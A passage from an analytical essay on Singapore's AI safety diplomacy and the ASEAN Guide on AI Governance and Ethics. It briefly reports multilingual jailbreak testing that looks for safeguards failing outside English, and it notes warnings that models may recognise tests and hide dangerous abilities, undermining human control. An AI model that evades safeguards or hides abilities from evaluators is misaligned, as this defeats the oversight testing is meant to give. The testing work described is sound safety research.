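Hirdaramani reported that Teo said at the summit that IMDA was working with the new British institute on tools for evaluating frontier models. On 22 November, about six months before Lee left office, the opposition member of parliament Louis Chua asked what the government would do after signing the Declaration. Teo's written reply, in *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2023), referred him to four earlier sittings and announced no new law. She said the government would build on the Declaration through research with the British institute, and would build on the mapping of AI Verify to the American framework through an existing working group with the United States.

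The Singapore Conference on AI opened on 4 December with delegates from 16 countries. Teo (2023), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*, said that its purpose was to find the critical questions whose answers would let AI serve the global good. She presented it as a complement to the Bletchley summit and the new United Nations advisory body, four of whose members attended. She justified holding it in Singapore partly with the familiar argument about the country's size, and added that no country can keep AI from crossing its borders. She compared the conference with Singapore's work on water, saying that the country had once imported up to 80% of its supply, learned to recycle water, and then shared what it knew.

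Lawrence Wong's government took the later steps. The Digital Trust Centre, which Lee's government had set up in 2022, became Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, a week after Lee stepped down, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). This was partly a change of title. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre shares the technical work with IMDA and still draws on its original grant. Within two weeks, the American government recognised the centre as a counterpart to its own institute, according to *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

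Britain and Singapore formalised their cooperation in a memorandum on 6 November 2024. It covers safety research, international standards, information sharing and joint test development. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) links it to the commitments made at Bletchley, but also to a memorandum on emerging technologies that the two countries had signed in June 2023, before the summit. According to Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, Teo said Singapore works in small groups because global talks are slow and it has to "move when we are able to".

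The first substantial tests appeared in February 2025. Singapore, which was co-leading the testing work of an international network of AI safety institutes, brought together experts from the network to test language models in ten languages, from Malay and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Developers train and test their safeguards mostly in English, so a model that refuses an English request for help with a violent crime might answer the same request in Malay. The testers looked for such gaps in five areas, including violent crime, privacy and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, also describes a challenge in which more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to draw cultural stereotypes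 out of four models. A multilingual country is well placed to do such work, but the work has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that had filled much of the agenda at Bletchley.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, nearly a year after Lee left office, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had drafted a text from existing research agendas. The participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it over several rounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sorts the resulting priorities into three kinds of work: measuring the risks of a system, building systems that behave as their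 designers intend, and monitoring and intervening after release.

The Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which began as the scientific report that countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support. Unlike the testing statement, the Consensus involved staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind working on the same text as researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all in a personal capacity. Song and colleagues argue that rivals can share some safety research without harming their own interests, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

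This is probably the best example of the influence Singapore's ministers had hoped for, because it depended on the trust of both sides and the ability to organise a good meeting rather than on market power. The text had to be narrow to win agreement, so it leaves out AI policy altogether. Researchers can agree that loss of control needs study without agreeing on what any government should do about it.

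A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes "interruptibility", which relates to Lee's off switch, among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also warns that AI behaviour which undermines human control is now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". A model that can tell when it is being tested may hide a dangerous ability until the test is over. And since frontier companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, their staff may struggle to check the AI doing the overseeing. Testing was the most promising way for a government to get ahead of the problem Lee described, but it is also vulnerable to AI that undermines human control.

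### Words and tests

Critics at the time called the summit empty. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expected the Declaration to have no "real impact on how AI is regulated". She pointed out that the European Union, the United States and the G7 all had more substantial measures under way. Participants at the summit had raised stronger ideas, such as turning voluntary commitments into law and making companies prove a model safe before deploying it, but left them for later meetings. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit neglected the harm AI was already doing to ordinary people.

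Bennett was right about the Declaration in Singapore's case, since the government's response to it did not change the law. But the summit did lead to work that people can inspect. In his closing remarks there, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for a network of safety institutes, and a year later one existed, with ten countries and the European Union as members. Singapore's institute has since run tests with its Japanese, Canadian and South Korean counterparts, including one on whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Singapore already had the centre, the money and the June 2023 memorandum, but the summit gave the work foreign partners and a clearer purpose.

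Singapore has made less progress in getting access to frontier models before their public release. In 2026 IMDA, the institute and Microsoft agreed to explore how governments might get access to frontier models for testing, and to write a white paper on it, TechNode Global reported. On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum with Teo's ministry on technical exchanges to evaluate its models. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund is one of the company's major backers, but *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) quotes Anthropic's regional policy head as saying that the country gets no priority access to unreleased models. The testing statement had never promised Singapore such access, but three years after Bletchley the government was negotiating with companies one at a time for closer access to their models.

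Singapore has also become more open to regulation. In February 2026 Teo compared AI users to people who buy a sofa from IKEA and rely on the shop to have tested it. She said policymakers had to work out which safety requirements should be mandatory. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported a plan that would give buyers some of that assurance. By September Teo was publicly raising the idea of AI safety regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), and Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Later that month Balakrishnan asked the United Nations for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*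 (2026) reported. Teo had discussed such an institution in Tallinn in 2023, but stressed then that the groundwork would take many years.

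## The Southeast Asian guide to AI governance

Singapore did most of the work of designing Southeast Asia's AI governance arrangements, whereas in GPAI and at Bletchley it joined ones that larger countries had designed. On 2 February 2024, about three months before Lee left office, the region's digital ministers met in Singapore and endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

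ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It had ten members at the time, with about 650 million people between them. It has no parliament and no power to make laws. Its members decide by consensus, so any government can block a text, and each government chooses what to do at home about the texts it lets through. In digital policy, senior officials and working groups prepare the documents, and the ministers meet once a year to approve them. Much of the bargaining is over before they arrive. The stamp on ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024) shows that governments had endorsed it by 31 January, the day before the Singapore meeting opened. (The stamp gives the year as 2023, presumably a typing error.)

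### From a line in a plan to an endorsed text

The Guide began with the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025 (ASEAN, 2021), which set out how the region could become a digital economy in five years. Action 2.7 of the plan called for a regional policy with best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. In February 2023, ASEAN's digital ministers met in Boracay, the Philippines, and welcomed the development of a guide that year, according to MDDI's *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023). Singapore was vice-chair of that meeting and would chair the next one.

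Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023) cited three officials as saying that Singapore was leading the talks on the draft by June. Singapore's communications ministry told Reuters only that it would be "collaborating" with other members as the 2024 chair. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that by October the draft, still confidential, was with technology companies for comment, including Meta, IBM and Google.

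The official accounts differ on how much of the work Singapore did. The Guide's conclusion credits all the member states, and Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*, likewise said that Singapore had "collaborated with fellow Member States". IMDA's later *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* describes the Guide as "led by Singapore" and names IMDA as the agency that led its development. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a register of AI policies, lists Singapore's communications ministry as the responsible organisation. Diplomats in a consensus body have good reason to share the credit, and a comparison of the Guide with Singapore's own framework supports IMDA's account.

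Teo chaired the February 2024 meeting, with Thailand's digital minister as vice-chair. Singapore held the rotating chair, which let it present the finished Guide at home. The ministers also adopted ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), two of whose seven points deal with AI. They agreed to encourage responsible data use by adopting regional guidelines such as the Guide, and to work together more on technologies such as generative AI, partly through a new working group. Neither the ministers' statement nor Teo's speech mentions Lee.

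### How the Guide works

The Guide opens with seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. These are broad enough that almost any government could accept them. The practical advice is in a framework with four components:

- **Internal governance:** a firm makes particular people responsible for its AI and trains them.
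- **Human involvement:** it decides how much control people should keep over each system's decisions.
- **Operations management:** it checks the data, tests the model and keeps monitoring it after release.
- **Stakeholder communication:** it tells people when it is using AI and gives them a way to ask questions or complain.

The guide's most specific advice is on human involvement. A firm estimates how severe and how probable the harm from a system could be, then picks one of three levels of control. With a human *in* the loop, the AI only makes recommendations and a person decides. With a human *over* the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can take over, like a driver in a car in self-driving mode. With a human *out of* the loop, the AI acts alone, as when a shopping site picks products to show a customer.

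The guide mentions a tool that predicts cardiac arrest only to illustrate explainability, but the same example can show how the whole procedure works. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on its wards in a month, 20 of whom will have a cardiac arrest. The tool flags 16 of those 20, and raises a false alarm for 98 of the other 980.

The hospital first rates the severity of harm as high, because a patient whom the tool misses may die. It also rates the probability as high, because the tool produces four misses and 98 false alarms a month. The Guide generally calls for a human in the loop where both ratings are high. The hospital should also consider whether a person can realistically do the job. A doctor can examine a patient within minutes of an alert, whereas nobody could approve each order in high-speed trading.

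The hospital therefore chooses a human in the loop. The tool raises an alert and shows the factors behind it, such as age and blood pressure, and a doctor decides what to do. Only 16 of the 114 alerts (about 14%) are correct, so the doctor has to examine the patient before starting treatment. The guide also warns of "rubber stamping", where people grow so used to a system being right that they approve its mistakes. The hospital records its reasoning in a risk assessment and reviews it as the tool or the patients change.

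Having a doctor in the loop does not help the four patients the tool misses, because there is no alert to overrule. Testing and monitoring should show how often this happens, but the hospital still needs ordinary ward rounds to find those patients. The three levels describe control over what an AI system recommends or does, so they are less useful when the danger is in what it fails to detect.

The Guide is voluntary and does not replace any country's laws. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, recommend or filter. For generative AI, it lists six risks, including deepfakes and the leaking of private data, but leaves detailed guidance for later. The Guide is for commercial and "non-military or dual-use applications". This clearly excludes weapons, which had dominated Balakrishnan's remarks on AI at the United Nations, but it is less clear whether the Guide covers a navigation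 system that a company sells to both farmers and armies.

### How much of it came from Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, which is legally part of IMDA, had already published much of the guide's advice in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

| Part | Singapore's framework (2020) | ASEAN Guide (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric | Seven |
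| Main components | Four | The same four, in almost the same words |
| Risk matrix | Severity and probability of harm | The same matrix, plus minimal, medium and high risk tiers |
| Human involvement | In, over and out of the loop | The same three levels, with some new examples |
| Risk assessment | A separate self-assessment guide | A template adapted from Singapore's guide |
| Case studies | Companies such as Mastercard and Grab | Six organisations, three of them Singaporean |
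| Advice to governments | None | National and regional recommendations |

The Guide copies some passages of PDPC's framework so closely that it repeats a grammatical mistake. Both describe the component on human involvement as "a methodology to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite", where "its" should be "their". The Guide also repeats the framework's footnote on other factors that a firm might weigh, such as whether a harm is reversible, including the examples of high-speed trading and driverless vehicles.

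The Guide says its risk assessment template is adapted from Singapore's self-assessment guide. The template has questions for firms on their objectives and then on each of the four components. Many of the resources it recommends are also Singaporean, including IMDA's data-sharing framework. Elsewhere, the Guide presents AI Verify as an example of a testing tool.

The Guide's six case studies come from a narrow part of the region. Three are from Singapore: the health technology company UCARE.AI, the government's Smart Nation Group and the education ministry. The others are from Aboitiz of the Philippines, Gojek of Indonesia and EY, a global professional services firm. UCARE.AI, which predicts hospital bills, had built its practices around Singapore's framework, so its case already promoted that framework. The Smart Nation Group's case is about large language models, which are generative AI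 and therefore outside the Guide's scope, and it was probably included because it was readily available.

The seven principles were an addition to Singapore's framework, for which PDPC had deliberately avoided writing new ethical principles on the grounds that plenty existed already. For the Guide, the drafters also consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. One of the seven principles, "privacy and data governance", is also a heading in the EU guidelines. The drafters added advice to governments on training workers, funding research and supporting start-ups, and proposed a regional working group. They also warned companies that a product acceptable in one Southeast Asian country may offend people in another, a point Singapore's framework had made more briefly.

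The new risk tiers were less successful. A system is in the high tier if it has "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm", and in the minimal tier if both are low. Read literally, this puts three of the matrix's four boxes in the high tier and leaves none for medium risk. A shopping site that often suggests the wrong shoes would count as high risk because it errs so often. PDPC had more sensibly concluded that an online shop needs no human in the loop if the harm is slight, however often it occurs. The Guide reaches the same conclusion about product recommendations elsewhere, so the literal reading can hardly be the intended one.

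Singapore strongly influenced the Guide's wording. It had a detailed text that companies were already using, and its neighbours accepted most of it as the common text. This fits the small-state argument that a country with little market power gains influence by bringing a good draft. But agreeing was easy because the Guide was not binding, so a government that disliked a passage could accept it and then ignore it. The copying therefore shows that other members found Singapore's approach acceptable, but it does not show that they would follow it.

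### A signal to the rest of the world?

Teo also called the Guide "an important signal" to AI developers and policymakers outside the region to keep the region's "needs and expectations in mind". She said a common set of guidelines would help them meet those needs more consistently. She also wanted small states to continue to be heard.

The argument makes commercial sense, because a developer is more likely to study one set of expectations for 650 million people than Singapore's alone. But the Guide contains few expectations that are particular to Southeast Asia. It encourages firms to train AI on enough data in their own languages and from their own region, and to respect local norms, but most of it would apply equally well in Canada. An IBM executive told Reuters that he was pleased the draft aligned closely with the American NIST framework. Companies that already followed NIST could largely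 carry on as before, which was good for interoperability but is weak evidence that the region was changing what developers do.

### The disagreement with the European Union

The European Union had wanted Asian governments to adopt rules similar to those in its AI Act, and in 2023, while it was still negotiating the act, its officials toured the region to persuade them, according to Reuters. The rules included making technology companies disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. The EU had reason to be hopeful, because many countries had modelled their data protection laws on its own during the previous decade.

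The draft ASEAN Guide was a setback to that effort. It had no category of unacceptable risk, and it left the details of risk assessment to companies and local regulators. Senior officials in three Southeast Asian countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the harms and benefits of AI. "We still want innovation," said one. Technology executives liked the draft because the region's laws were already complicated. Rules on censorship and hate speech differ widely between countries, for example, and Thailand has laws against criticising its monarchy.

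European officials played down the conflict. A European Commission spokesperson said the EU was "not seeking full harmonisation" and wanted similar principles. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, thought the two sides could bridge their differences if they agreed on basic human rights.

The Guide and the AI Act were fairly close on principles, but they differed over what happens when a company or government ignores those principles. For example, a city might want to score its residents on their social behaviour and use the scores to decide who gets public housing. The AI Act bans this kind of scoring. Under the Guide, the city would probably rate the system as high risk, put an official in charge of each decision, and go ahead unless a national law prevented it. Officials who worry about regulating too early have a good argument for delaying detailed technical rules,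 but a weaker one for having no bans at all, because some uses are objectionable however well the technology works.

The two blocs still worked together despite the disagreement. At the same meeting in February 2024, the ministers welcomed a plan for digital cooperation with the EU that included AI governance, according to ASEAN. They also launched a joint guide to the contract clauses companies use to send personal data between the two regions. Each side kept its own clauses, and the guide explained how a business could satisfy both. This was much closer to Singapore's idea of interoperability than a Southeast Asian copy of the AI Act would have been.

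### Does voluntary guidance protect people?

The Guide leaves the main responsibility with the organisations that build and use AI, with governments in a supporting role. Fong (2025) points out in *From Paper to Practice* that this flexibility could make the Guide ineffective. For example, the banks that ignore its advice will be the careless ones, which pose the greater danger to their customers.

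Protection also depends on where a person lives. A recruitment company might use the same biased tool to reject applicants in two countries, only one of which has a regulator with the staff and legal power to investigate how the company used the applicants' data and order it to stop. The Guide tells the company to test for bias and let people ask for a review in both countries, but if the company refuses, only applicants in the country with that regulator can seek help from one.

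Fong nevertheless considers the light approach a better fit for the region. ASEAN has no central legislature, and its members differ widely in their digital skills and their capacity to regulate. She thinks a more ambitious text would "miss the mark". The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* presents the voluntary framework as a way for countries at different stages of development to take part. The framework also lets them tailor governance to their own circumstances, as Trajano points out in *Charting ASEAN’s Path to AI Governance* (2025). These are good reasons for ASEAN not to have passed an AI Act, which it had no power to do anyway, but they do less to explain why members with capable regulators should stop at advice.

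### The working group and the first AI law

ASEAN set up the working group in March 2024, at a retreat for officials in Phnom Penh, while Lee was still prime minister. IMDA chairs it. In January 2025 the digital ministers widened its job from AI governance to coordinating all of ASEAN's work on AI, including cooperation with partners such as the United States and China. MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* says that Singapore "established and convened" the group. Chairing the group may prove more useful to Singapore than the Guide itself, because the chair of a permanent group can keep proposing new texts as old ones go out of date.

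The group's first major product, released on 17 January 2025, was a supplement on generative AI, which filled the largest gap in the original guide. According to IMDA, the supplement gives policymakers recommendations on the six risks that the 2024 drafters had listed and discusses the risks of highly advanced models, the subject of the Bletchley summit. The group has continued to work closely with large technology companies. In 2025 it held a seminar with Microsoft and ran a course for AI policy leaders with Google and a Singapore university. Officials from poorer members probably benefit from such training, although it comes partly from companies whose products they may later have to regulate.

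In February 2025, ASEAN followed the Guide with a roadmap for responsible AI that runs to 2030 and tiers its actions so that members need not all do the same things at once (ASEAN, 2025). Later that year, ASEAN's leaders agreed to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network. The digital ministers took up that decision and a new masterplan in Hanoi in 2026, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*.

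When the Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, one of the bloc's economic priorities was a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI, according to slides from Development Asia (2026). Such a declaration is much easier to agree on by consensus than a law.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and places legal duties on the organisations that supply and use them. It does not conflict with the Guide, which allows for "existing or upcoming laws", but companies that sell AI in Vietnam now have a regulator to satisfy as well as ASEAN's advice to consider. If other members pass laws with different definitions of high risk, the Guide will have done little for interoperability. Development Asia already lists "governance fragmentation" first among the region's AI challenges.

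Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. Teo said in June 2026 that the country would use the year to bring businesses, workers and governments together "to use AI better", according to The Star's *Singapore to lead Asean AI push* (2026).
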